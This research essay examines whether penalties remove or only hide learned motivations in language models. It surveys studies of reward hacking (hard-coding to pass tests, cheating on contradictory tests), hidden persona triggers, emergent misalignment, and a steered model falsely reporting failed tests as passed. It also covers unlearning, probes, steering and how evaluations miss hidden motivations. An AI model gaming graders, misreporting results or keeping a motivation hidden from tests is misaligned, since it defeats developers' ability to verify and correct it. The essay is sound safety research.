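| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The cues alone don't cause the misaligned answers. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave none in response to the Python prompt, and models trained on secure code gave almost none when told the answer was for a class.

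The most striking figures come from mixing, which is not much like a penalty. The harmful examples were all code and the harmless ones were all chat, so a model could learn from the start to misbehave only when a prompt looked like code. In the two-weight model, with p standing for a code-like prompt, this would give w = 0 and v = 2. There would be no general push to suppress on other prompts. The 22.3% therefore shows that ordinary questions can fail to reveal a motivation, but not that training had hidden one that used to be general.

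Training on harmless chat afterwards, which is closer to penalizing a behavior that a model has already learned, worked much better. With the cue, the behavior appeared in 0.41% of answers, or about ten of the 2,400 sampled (100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three models). That is still about ten times the rate without the cue, and the researchers found similar results with a different set of harmless examples. But if these answers are what remains of the original tendency, most of it is gone even when the cue is present.

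Dubiński and colleagues cite a more worrying result from reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the models' misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when they worked as agents. Dubiński and colleagues' own experiments used only small-scale supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how often misalignment persists this way after reinforcement learning.

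They also found that triggers can be hard to guess. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, these models almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without it did so 31% of the time. When tested with the instruction, the models trained with it gave that name nearly every time. Many also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but shares most of the words.

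### When the rate matches a clean network

Suppose developers train a model to pick whichever answer a note in the prompt recommends, then retrain it to give the correct answers to the same kind of questions. Afterwards it picks the recommended answer 30% of the time, the same rate as a model that never learned to follow the notes. The matching rates don't show that the retraining erased the habit.

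That doesn't follow, even if the two rates are exactly equal. In this invented example, the average hides a large difference:

| Questions | Clean model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Half with the note in the usual format | 30% | 10% |
| Half with the note in a new format | 30% | 50% |
| All questions | 30% | 30% |

The retrained model avoids the recommended answer in the format it saw during retraining but still favors it in other formats. Developers would have to compare it with the clean model in each format separately to find this. If they tested only the retraining format, they would see it give the recommended answer less often than the clean model does, and might think the retraining had worked better than they had hoped.

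A difference may also be too small to notice. If two models both have a true rate of 30% and each answers 1,000 questions, chance alone can easily produce a gap of four percentage points between them. If one model still followed the note every time on 1% of the questions, its average would rise by only 0.7 points.

Matching rates are still useful evidence, especially if they still match after both models get the same further training on ordinary tasks. They rule out a strong and general tendency to follow the notes. But developers who plant a habit know which questions to use in retraining and what to look for afterwards, and they may know neither when a motivation arose by accident.

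### Changing what the model believes

Changing the prompt can bring back a behavior without revealing its purpose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing what a model believes about its grader, as in the promise-breaking experiment with o3.

The model is fine-tuned on invented documents instead of being told the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognize such a statement as a test. When a prompt included a conflict between the grader and the user, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and sided with the user.

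Changing one belief is not enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and starts using it, it may have inferred that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore give the grader and another party opposite preferences, and swap them in a second copy of the model. For a feature f, such as double quotation marks, the measure is

(rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't) − (rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader doesn't)

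Any side effect of the fine-tuning that is the same in both copies cancels out. When f is completing the task, the gap on the promise-breaking task is 78 points for the late o3 snapshot and 16 points for the early one.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure's results matched whom each copy was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it did not show that the user-pleasing copy favored users over the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned toward the grader. They also tested a copy that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style feature, that copy's average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

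This test could distinguish between several of the networks that a penalty on hard-coding might produce. The predictions below assume that the network adopts the new beliefs and knows it could hard-code.

| Effect of the penalty | Hard-codes if it believes the grader rewards this? | Uses the grader's preferred quotation marks against the user's wishes? |
|---|---|---|
| The push toward full marks is gone | No | No |
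| The push remains, but so does a learned aversion to hard-coding | Rarely | Yes |
| The push remains, but the network expects the grader to catch hard-coding | Yes | Yes |

The quotation marks matter because nobody penalized them. An aversion to hard-coding would hide the underlying motivation on the task where developers are most likely to look for it, but there is no reason to expect it to affect punctuation. Højmark and colleagues used snapshots without safety training, so they haven't shown how a penalty changes the gap. They raise the possibility that training against bad behavior changes only what a model believes about rewards.

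A gap of zero may mean that the push is gone or that the fine-tuning failed. Højmark and colleagues found that models could sometimes recall the new facts when asked but did not use them in a task. They had to adjust the method extensively before it worked reliably, and they expect that future models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs. If motivations are bundles of computations tied to particular contexts, a model could also ignore the grader when choosing quotation marks but still aim for full marks when it sees a weak set of tests.

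### How many contexts are enough?

If a model hard-codes zero times in 10,000 independent attempts, we can be fairly confident that its rate is below about 0.03%. But this applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as those 10,000, and the rate could be higher on a kind of task that the developers left out.

Whether a finite set of tests can cover every context depends on how the features of a context combine. Suppose that nine features of a prompt can each be present or absent, and that each adds a fixed amount to the drive toward hard-coding. The drive then depends on ten numbers, w and nine context weights. If developers could measure the drive exactly, they could calculate it for every combination from ten well-chosen prompts. If the features can interact in any way, developers would have to test all 512 combinations. With 30 features, there are more than a billion combinations, and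 10,000 random prompts would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a particular one.

Real triggers are probably not that arbitrary. The triggers Dubiński and colleagues found mostly resembled the training data or the inoculation prompt, so developers who know how a model learned a behavior can choose much better tests than random ones. But the researchers point out that someone who doesn't know about the bad data is unlikely to guess the triggers.

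Someone who claims that a motivation survived can always say that the right context hasn't come up yet. Vaverková and colleagues describe a similar problem in memory research. When a procedure fails to make a memory open to change, researchers can say that the conditions weren't right, so no result can count against the theory. To avoid this, someone who suspects a hidden motivation should name the context that would reveal it before running the test, and predict that a comparison network without the motivation would behave differently there. Otherwise, even if the behavior returns, it is weak evidence that the motivation survived, since almost any capable model will hard-code under some prompt.

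The network's behavior on the prompts that developers have tried can't show whether other features interact in some new way. That depends on how the network combines features, which is a property of its weights and activations.

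## What can be read from inside the network

Developers can also look for a suppressed motivation in a network's activations instead of waiting for a prompt to reveal it. Most tests for this come from research on unlearning knowledge.

### What a probe can find

Suppose developers want to know whether the penalized coding model still detects weak graders. They collect a few thousand prompts, half with weak graders and half with sound ones, run them through the model without changing its weights, and record the activations at one layer. They train a probe, often a linear one, to predict from these activations which kind of grader each prompt had. If the probe predicts well on new prompts, that layer contains information about whether the grader is weak.

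The rest of the network may not use the information a probe detects. A later layer could multiply the relevant direction by zero, and the probe would score just as well. *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes the availability of information from its causal use, and cites probes that recovered the correct answer from models that were giving a wrong one. The probe may also have learned something other than what the developers intended. If every prompt with a weak grader contains the words "five tests", the probe can score well just by detecting those words. *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that directions for harm can depend on surface cues like this, so high accuracy on familiar data is often misleading.

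A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success because another probe might have worked, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out. For example, RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the activations for forgotten material away from their usual values, had looked effective under linear probes. But in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a more powerful probe that generates whole answers, and they recovered much more of the hazardous biology that the model was supposed to have forgotten.

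Their probe starts as a copy of the model's output layer. The researchers train it on 80% of the forgotten questions to produce answers from the activations at one layer, then test it on the other 20%. Asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a treated model answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the output gave the correct year, 2005.

A powerful probe can also learn some of the answers itself. One of the benchmarks has 400 questions about 20 invented authors, so the probe may train on several questions about an author and then be tested on another question about the same author. Training the same probe on a model that was never trained on these authors would show how well the probe does without information about them from the model.

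### Putting the old features back

In a restoration test, researchers put part of the original model's activity back into a treated model and check whether the lost behavior returns. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test on image classifiers in *Suppression or Deletion*. They fine-tuned a pretrained vision model on ten kinds of image, then used twelve unlearning methods to make it stop recognizing one kind, birds in one dataset and gas pumps in another.

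They found the relevant features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. They selected the features that best distinguished the category, 20 for birds and 40 for gas pumps. Switching these off lowered accuracy on that category by 83 to 99 percentage points and hardly affected the other categories.

They then showed the same picture to the original and the treated model. If a feature had the value o in the original and u in the treated model, they replaced u with

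u + α(o − u)

and let the treated model's remaining layers classify the picture. Setting α to 1 would restore the original value. They set it to 10, so a feature that had fallen from 1 to 0 came back at 10. The table shows accuracy on the unlearned category before restoration and at whichever of three layers restoration worked best.

| Method | Birds, before | Birds, restored | Gas pumps, before | Gas pumps, restored |
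|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Finetune | 46.9% | 94.0% | 0% | 84.7% |
| AdvNegGrad | 0% | 100% | 0% | 82.0% |
| RandomLabel | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 0% | 95.9% |
| SalUn | 0% | 96.3% | 0% | 100% |
| L1-Sparse | 0% | 99.4% | 0% | 96.9% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 86.7% | 0% | 82.3% |
| SSD | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0% | 38.6% |
| CF-K | 12.2% | 27.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
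| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row makes it hard to accept Jang and colleagues' conclusion that most of these methods only suppress the category, while EU-K deletes it. Retrain goes back to the pretrained model and fine-tunes it without the unlearned category, which produces the network that the other methods are meant to approximate. Restoration still raised its accuracy from 0% to almost 100%. Jang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to features left over from pretraining. If so, a high score doesn't show that an unlearning method left behind anything that fine-tuning on birds had added. Only two results exceed Retrain's score at the same layer by more than about 6 points, both for gas pumps: L1-Sparse by 41 points at layer 8, and SalUn by 12 points at layer 9.

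The restoration may also have supplied what was missing instead of uncovering it. The restored values come from the original model's response to the same picture, so the original model had already recognized the bird before those values were put into the treated model. Restoring a single bias, as Samanta and colleagues did in their small autoencoder, avoids this problem because a bias is the same for every input and so carries no information about which inputs contain the feature.

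The score of 0% for EU-K is also ambiguous. In its original form, EU-K resets and retrains only a network's last layers. If researchers test layers that come before the reset ones, u equals o and the formula changes nothing, so the score would be 0% even if the features were fully intact.

One control is to compute the restoring signal from material that doesn't contain the forgotten answers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) used a separate set of questions to compare a language model's activations before and after unlearning, then added the difference to the model being tested. This brought back forgotten answers that the signal could not have contained.

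As with retraining on harmless data, a capable model might start hard-coding anyway, so developers would need to add the same signal to a comparison network. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, made this kind of comparison for image classifiers. They generated random points in activation space, labeled the ones the classifier was least sure about as the forgotten category, and retrained only the final layer. They subtracted the result for a network that never saw the category. For some unlearning methods, the category came back more strongly than in that network.

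Large interventions also risk triggering pathways that the network doesn't normally use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution, where they can trigger such pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in language models and trained interventions to switch a model's choice between "he" and "she". The planted pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but with three of the four kinds, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions worked mostly through them.

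Liu and Chen could usually detect this by holding later neurons within their natural ranges and checking whether the effect disappeared. The check was unreliable for the fourth kind of pathway, in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their ranges, but about 30% did in Qwen2.5-7B for one type of intervention. A restoration with α set to 10 needs this kind of check.

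### What the output reveals and what the hidden layers keep

Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model's output can reveal almost nothing about a forgotten answer while its hidden layers still contain a lot of information about it. Let S be the content of the correct answer, C the text so far, R the activations just before the output layer, and Z the next token the model produces. The mutual information I(S; R) measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about S.

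Suppose that S affects the activations only along one direction, v. Let μ_S be their average position along v for content S, and let τ² be the variance of the random scatter around that average. The first bound is

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

N(μ_S), the entropy power, measures how widely μ_S varies with the content, and it equals the variance if μ_S follows a normal distribution. The hidden layer therefore keeps more information when different answers lie further apart relative to the scatter. The second bound is

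I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

where ε measures how unevenly a step along v changes the scores of the possible next tokens. If the step raises every score by the same amount, softmax cancels the change and ε is 0.

For example, suppose μ_S is normally distributed with variance 4, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.1. The hidden layer then keeps at least 1.16 bits of information about the answer, while the output reveals at most 0.06 bits. The first bound depends on the earlier layers and the second on the output layer, so training can make the output uninformative without changing what the earlier layers keep.

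The two bounds measure slightly different things, because only the second takes the text so far, C, as given. In a real model, that text fully determines the activations, so someone who already has it learns nothing more about the correct answer from the activations or the output. The second quantity would therefore be zero even for a model that answers every question correctly. The proof of the second bound also works without taking C as given, and the two bounds can then be compared fairly.

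A bigger problem for judging removal is that mutual information doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Activations that only record the question "What is the capital of France?" contain full information about the answer for anyone who knows geography. A network that never learned any geography could therefore have a high I(S; R). The bounds show that a fact can remain inside a network when the output doesn't reveal it, but researchers need other tests to find out whether it did.

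Reisizadeh and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether information that a probe can read makes relearning easier. They trained models to defeat their probes, then retrained them for 75 steps on some of the forgotten material. On news articles, these models' verbatim recall score rose to 27, compared with 40 to 79 for models treated with other methods. On the invented authors, the probe-defeating models recovered exactly as much as models treated with NPO, a standard method.

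### What a test for a motivation has to show

Researchers can try to train a probe to predict a forgotten year, because the year is the answer to some questions and not others. A motivation to get full marks might be equally strong on every coding task, which would leave no variation for a probe to predict. Tasks do differ in whether the grader is weak and whether a program exploits it. A probe for grader exploitation may therefore detect only that the model recognizes exploitation, which it also needs to do for honest auditing.

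To find a motivation, developers have to change something inside the network and see whether its choices change. A drop in hard-coding is not enough to identify the motivation, because in the two-factor model, where the drive is a·b, hard-coding stops if either the push a or the detector b goes to zero. The table shows what we would expect if an intervention switched off different parts of the coding model.

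| Part switched off | Hard-codes on its own? | Identifies weak graders when asked? | Hard-codes on request? | Tries other ways to cheat the grader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of weak graders | No | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Skill at hard-coding | No | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Habit of hard-coding | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Push toward full marks | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If an internal state is a motivation, weakening it should change the network's choices across situations without impairing recognition or skill. Strengthening it should have the opposite effect on choices, and a random change of the same size should have little effect. If motivations are shards, each active only in certain situations, an intervention should affect fewer situations at once.

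Zhao and colleagues came close to meeting part of this standard when they made a model refuse without reversing its judgment of what was harmful. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) scores steered models on exploit behavior and task success, which measures skill but not recognition.

### Directions that track or change choices

Researchers often look for a trait or state by averaging a model's activations over text that shows it and subtracting the average over text that doesn't. They can then measure the model's activations along the resulting direction, or add the direction to the activations to steer the model. They have found such directions for character traits, emotions and states related to reward.

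Some of these directions track a behavior without showing what drives it. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a "shortcut" direction became more active during reinforcement learning as two small models exploited their reward more often. But the same pattern would appear if the direction only represented the shortcut the models were taking and did not drive them to take it.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built a direction to represent whether a model is on the right track. They trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to prefer a particular word, and the share of trials in which that word had the highest value on the axis rose from 21% to 36%. Training had made the preference partly readable inside the network. But when they raised an option's value in the prompt, the model didn't choose it more often. The axis seems to measure confidence in what the model is already doing, so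 it fails as a test for a motivation.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found a direction that does change choices. They built it from stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task whose contradictory tests it could pass only by cheating. Without steering, the model cheated 97% of the time. The table shows what happened as they subtracted more of the "task badness" direction. The last column covers only runs without cheating.

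| Amount subtracted (share of typical activation size) | Cheating rate | Replies to a failed test that point out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At the weakest of these doses, recognition remained intact and scores on general ability tests changed by less than two points. A random direction had no effect on cheating. At the strongest dose, the model often reported that failing tests had passed, so it stopped cheating at least partly because it no longer noticed that it was failing. It still solved the ordinary version of the task in all 20 attempts, so a test of skill alone would not have revealed the damage.

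On another task, adding the direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%. The results were less consistent elsewhere. In a Gemma model, adding the direction increased cheating on one task and subtracting it reduced cheating, but neither had an effect on another task, where the model may not have represented copying as forbidden. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the direction reduced cheating, but adding it did not increase it. The changes needed to affect cheating in Qwen were also about ten times larger than the rise that occurs naturally before the model cheats.

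Even the best of these results may not concern a motivation to pass the tests. In the runs where the model did not cheat after moderate steering, it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit, so it was still trying to pass. Task badness looks more like the pressure under which a model gives up on honest methods than like its goal.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations of passages in which it decided to cheat with those of passages in which it declined. The model is considering a cheat in both, so subtracting one set of representations from the other should remove much of what they share, including recognition of the cheat, and keep the difference between deciding to cheat and declining. Without steering, the model cheated on 27% of impossible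 tasks and solved 75% of ordinary ones.

The researchers also tried *capping*, which reduces activity along a direction only when it exceeds a threshold. Capping lowered cheating to 3% or less without a significant drop in ordinary problem-solving. This result is better evidence than one from subtracting a fixed amount, which could work by adding an opposing push even if the original push was absent. Showing that recognition also survived would require the steered model to identify cheats when asked and write one on request.

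The effect of steering carried over to tasks outside coding, though the researchers had to choose new thresholds. Steering toward cheating also made characters in the model's short stories lie more often. The words most closely associated with the direction include "trick" and "disguise". The direction may therefore be a general representation of trickery that the model uses both to write about dishonest characters and to choose its own actions.

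Neither steering study examined what remained after a penalty. Developers could test this by identifying a direction that passes these tests before the penalty and then deleting it from the penalized model. In the two-weight model, deleting w from the cancelled network would lower the drive from 0 to −2, while deleting it from the shrunk network would change nothing. Unlike restoration, deletion can't supply a missing push. Because the penalized model would already rarely hard-code, developers would have to measure the scores of possible programs instead of counting how often it hard-codes.

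This test would miss a push that a closed gate blocks, because deleting it wouldn't change the output. It could also miss a push that the penalty had moved to a different direction. If deletion did change the scores, developers would need to delete the same direction from a comparison network to check that they hadn't just damaged something useful.

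## Whether the distinction should be kept, graded or replaced

A network can pass one test for removal and fail another. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. When the researchers retrained it on secure code, their main misalignment score returned to normal within 35 steps, but some other measures took much longer. When they retrained such a model on health data instead, an internal feature associated with misalignment became less active but stayed above its original level.

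Someone who keeps the two categories would say that the 35 steps of retraining either removed the misalignment or suppressed it, and that we need better tests to find out which. Others would say that the retraining removed it to some degree, that the answer depends on what happens to the model next, or that we shouldn't ask which it was.

### Keeping two categories

The distinction between removal and suppression is useful because networks with the same outputs can respond differently to later training. Two student networks trained to copy the same teacher relearned Korean at very different speeds. Lee and colleagues conclude that training can drastically change a model's behavior while leaving its capabilities intact.

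Such a difference can also be visible inside the network. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning, describes an experiment that used gradient ascent to make a model forget some invented material. The researchers then compared the model's activations on the forgotten material, on similar material it was meant to keep, and on similar material it had never seen. The activations on the forgotten material formed a separate cluster, while the other two sets stayed close together. If the model had lost the forgotten material, it should have treated it like the unseen material, so the model still distinguished what it was supposed to have forgotten. In another experiment, models that had undergone unlearning failed to answer an ordinary question when a question about forgotten material came just before or after it.

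A model's training history can affect its later behavior as well as its knowledge. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models to behave safely, weakened this behavior with other training, and then taught it again. The models learned it faster the second time. For a single choice, they show that a small update changes the rate P of a behavior by about

P(1 − P) · Σ_j (q_j − r_j)·Δz_j

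where Δz_j is the change in option j's score, q_j is the option's share of the choices that show the behavior, and r_j is its share of the choices that don't. Suppose two models each hard-code 2% of the time and otherwise write the same honest program. One nearly always hard-codes with a lookup table, and the other with a chain of if-statements. If we fine-tune both on lookup tables, the first step raises the rate of hard-coding about twice as fast in the model that already used them. Anyone who read the programs instead of counting them would have seen this difference in advance, so faster relearning doesn't always come from something hidden.

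The two-way distinction is hard to keep because the differences between networks don't fall into two groups. In the two-weight model, gradient descent shrank the original push by half and cancelled the rest. A closed gate blocks a push without opposing it, and a network can relearn quickly just because it kept a useful detector. Classifying methods by what their designers intended doesn't help either. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether they are meant to remove knowledge or suppress it, but conclude that gradient ascent, the main method meant for removal, works much like suppression.

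### Grading removal

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two categories with three levels, each of which should protect against a more capable attacker than the one before.

| Level | What it requires | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral suppression | The model doesn't produce the forgotten material under ordinary prompts | Holds against casual users |
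| Representation-level attenuation | The material has less influence on internal representations, though partial recovery may be possible | Makes recovery harder for people who know how the model was built |
| True forgetting | The model is equivalent to one trained from scratch without the material | Holds even against people with full access to the weights |

Some researchers found no method that reliably achieves true forgetting. A graded distinction suits gradual processes, such as weight decay slowly shrinking a motivation whose effect on behavior has been cancelled. It also lets developers report partial progress without deciding at what point a motivation is gone.

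But the three levels don't form a single scale, because a network can reach true forgetting without meeting the requirement for behavioral suppression. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that a network retrained without certain examples may still get them right by generalizing from the remaining examples. It would then count as having truly forgotten material it can still produce.

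Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish *untraining*, which removes the influence of particular examples, from *unlearning*, which removes the influence of every example of a behavior. This distinction helps when someone can identify the relevant examples. But they admit that a general capability, such as detecting edges in images, may come from so many examples that there is no natural set to leave out. A learned motivation to get full marks could be similar, since almost any graded task might strengthen it.

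True forgetting also depends on more than the network's current state. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that different datasets can produce the same trained model but require very different models after the same examples are deleted. Suppose a model stores only the largest number in its training data. The datasets {3, 9} and {7, 9} both produce a model that stores 9. After the 9 is deleted, the first model should store 3 and the second 7, but the original model doesn't show which number is correct. By this standard, two identical networks could be at different levels.

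The evidence from language models also points to more than one scale. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made versions of a Llama model unlearn a hazardous area of biology, then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways. Three underlying scores accounted for 89% of the variation in the results of these 11 tests across 65 models. The tests therefore overlap a lot, but one number doesn't summarize them well.

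That analysis alone can't rule out a single scale, because tests that respond to the same underlying depth in different nonlinear ways could also produce several scores. The change in the ranking of methods is harder to explain with a single scale. After the most effective prompts, the model treated with RMU answered 34% of the questions correctly, and the one treated with representation rerouting answered 28%. After the most effective changes to activations or weights, the figures were 57% for RMU and 66% for representation rerouting, so we can't say which method removed more without saying which test matters.

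A model can also refuse to answer without losing the knowledge, or the reverse. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) trains one component to suppress knowledge and another to teach refusal. Without the knowledge component, the model still refused strongly but had forgotten less. It refused much less appropriately when it had the knowledge component but not the refusal component.

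Any grade also applies to a particular network, not to the method that produced it. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), models learned the same three types of response in six different orders and then unlearned one of the types. With four of the orders, the models stopped giving the targeted wording but still gave paraphrases of it. With the other two, they stopped giving both. Developers who grade removal should report several scores for each network, not a single level.

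### Removal relative to a set of changes

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should say exactly what they guarantee and which reference model they are comparing with. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for matching a network retrained without a specified set of examples, and use other words for refusal or suppression. Nobody can list all the examples behind a motivation, so claims about removing one need a different guarantee. We could define it this way:

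Removal is defined relative to a set of changes and a limit on the resources each change may use. A motivation is removed if no change in the set can bring it back within its limit using fewer resources than the same change needs in the comparison networks.

In symbols, every change i in the set has to satisfy

min(c_i(N), B_i) ≥ min(c_i(C), B_i)

Here c_i(N) is the smallest amount of change i that makes the penalized network N show the motivation again, c_i(C) is the smallest amount that makes a comparison network C show it, and B_i is the budget. If the motivation never appears, c_i is infinite. The comparison networks have the same abilities as N but never had the motivation, and c_i(N) counts as lower only if it falls below their normal range.

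The two-weight model shows how a network can pass one test and fail another. After a penalty in one prompt format, the network has w = 1 and v = −1, while the comparison network has w = 0 and v = 0. Suppose the motivation counts as having returned when the drive reaches 0.8, and each step of reward for hard-coding raises every active weight by 0.1. We also consider ordinary training that happens to shrink v by 2% per step without changing w, and measure its effect on the drive in the original format.

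| Change | Steps for the penalized network | Steps for the comparison network | Removed, with a budget of 50 steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hard-coding in the original format | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Reward hard-coding in a new format | 0 | 8 | No |
| Ordinary training that shrinks v | 80 | Never returns | Yes |

The penalty removed the motivation relative to retraining in the original format, but not relative to retraining in a new format, where the drive is already 1 before any training. With a budget of 100 steps, the network would fail the test with ordinary training too. People who disagree about whether an internal suppressor masks a motivation or removes it can still agree on all these numbers.

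The budget matters in real models as well. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a way to prevent broad misalignment by constraining certain internal features during fine-tuning. It worked for one pass through the training data, but misalignment eventually emerged with further training. Although the method was meant to prevent a tendency rather than remove one, someone who stopped after one pass would have missed the failure.

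### Who chooses the changes?

Developers could make this definition easy to satisfy by testing only changes they expect their network to withstand. Shankar and colleagues compare current evaluations of unlearning to a security test that checks whether a lock is engaged but not whether it can be picked.

Critics could also choose changes that are too powerful. Ren and colleagues describe attacks that optimize the numbers a model receives in place of words. These attacks can make a model produce information it never learned, so their success doesn't show that the information was there. The comparison network prevents this mistake, because the attack should work about equally well on it. Such a change is therefore uninformative, but it doesn't make the penalized network fail. Leaving out a change is more serious, because the test can then miss a motivation that is still there.

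Developers can guard against omissions by using tests harsher than anything the network is likely to face, as engineers design buildings for several times the expected load. Che and colleagues found some support for this. In 64 of their 65 models, the more effective of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt-based attacks. It also did at least as well as private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute in 60 of the 65. If motivations worked the same way, developers wouldn't have to guess every prompt that might reveal one.

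But a harsher test doesn't always reveal more. In the table above, simply switching to a new format brings the drive back, but retraining the network in the original format doesn't. A better list of tests would start from what will happen to the network, such as unfamiliar tasks, further training or distillation into a smaller model. People other than the developers should be able to add to the list, and everyone should agree on it before seeing the results.

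Even with a good list, the measurements can be misleading. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase a model's misalignment almost at once. The researchers later found that differences in response length explained most of this effect. When they controlled for length, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A behavior could also seem to return quickly because of such a difference, so the training data in these tests should differ only in the behavior that developers want to study.

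### Does the cost of return measure motivation?

If a motivation returns after little retraining, that might show only that the network is capable. Comparison networks that have the same abilities but never had the motivation are supposed to correct for this. They may be hard to produce, because a network might become good at exploiting graders only through practice, and practice that earns reward could give it the motivation. Developers could instead teach the skill with examples in which users explicitly ask for hard-coded programs, then check that the network doesn't write them when nobody asks.

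They could also measure ability and willingness separately. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method that estimates a model's abilities in controlled tasks, then calculates the best result those abilities allow, to see how fully the model uses them in pursuit of a goal. For example, if retraining raises the success rate of hard-coding on request from 60% to 95%, but unrequested hard-coding stays at 1%, the retraining has improved the skill without bringing back the motivation.

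Even if unrequested hard-coding returned, it might be only a habit, so developers would also need a test like the one with quotation marks. With these precautions, how hard it is to bring the behavior back can be evidence about a motivation, rather than mostly a measure of capability and habit.

We also have to decide how broadly to describe the motivation. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs toward some cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, the coding model might aim for full marks from one grader, full marks from any grader, or the approval of whoever is evaluating it. A penalty could remove the narrowest of these aims and leave the broadest. We can't work out from the definition which aim matters, but developers who use it have to say which one they tested.

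### Dropping the question

Some philosophers would say that a motivation isn't the kind of thing a penalty could remove from a network or leave hidden inside it. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes a method of predicting behavior, the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett argues that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behavior this method predicts reliably and in detail.

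On this view, desires are real patterns in behavior and need not correspond to separate internal parts. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker from physics alone. They would still miss something if they didn't notice that the broker could have placed the same order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Whether the penalized model still wants full marks then depends on whether the best account of its behavior includes that desire. If two accounts tie for best, there may be no fact about which desires the model has.

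Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement depends on how we choose to model the system. They also doubt that goals have a recognizable form inside networks. In one experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Their probes did no better than chance. But we could probably still identify the task by running each network on examples of both, since the weights determine how well it does on each. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the weights leave the task undetermined.

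Dennett thinks we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact, so whether a system has a desire isn't merely up to the observer. If a penalized model starts hard-coding again whenever the prompt format changes, an account that includes a desire for full marks may predict its behavior better than one that doesn't. Dennett's view can therefore keep much of the distinction between removal and suppression. The distinction is lost only when no input could reveal a difference, as when the shrunk and the cancelled network always have p = 1.

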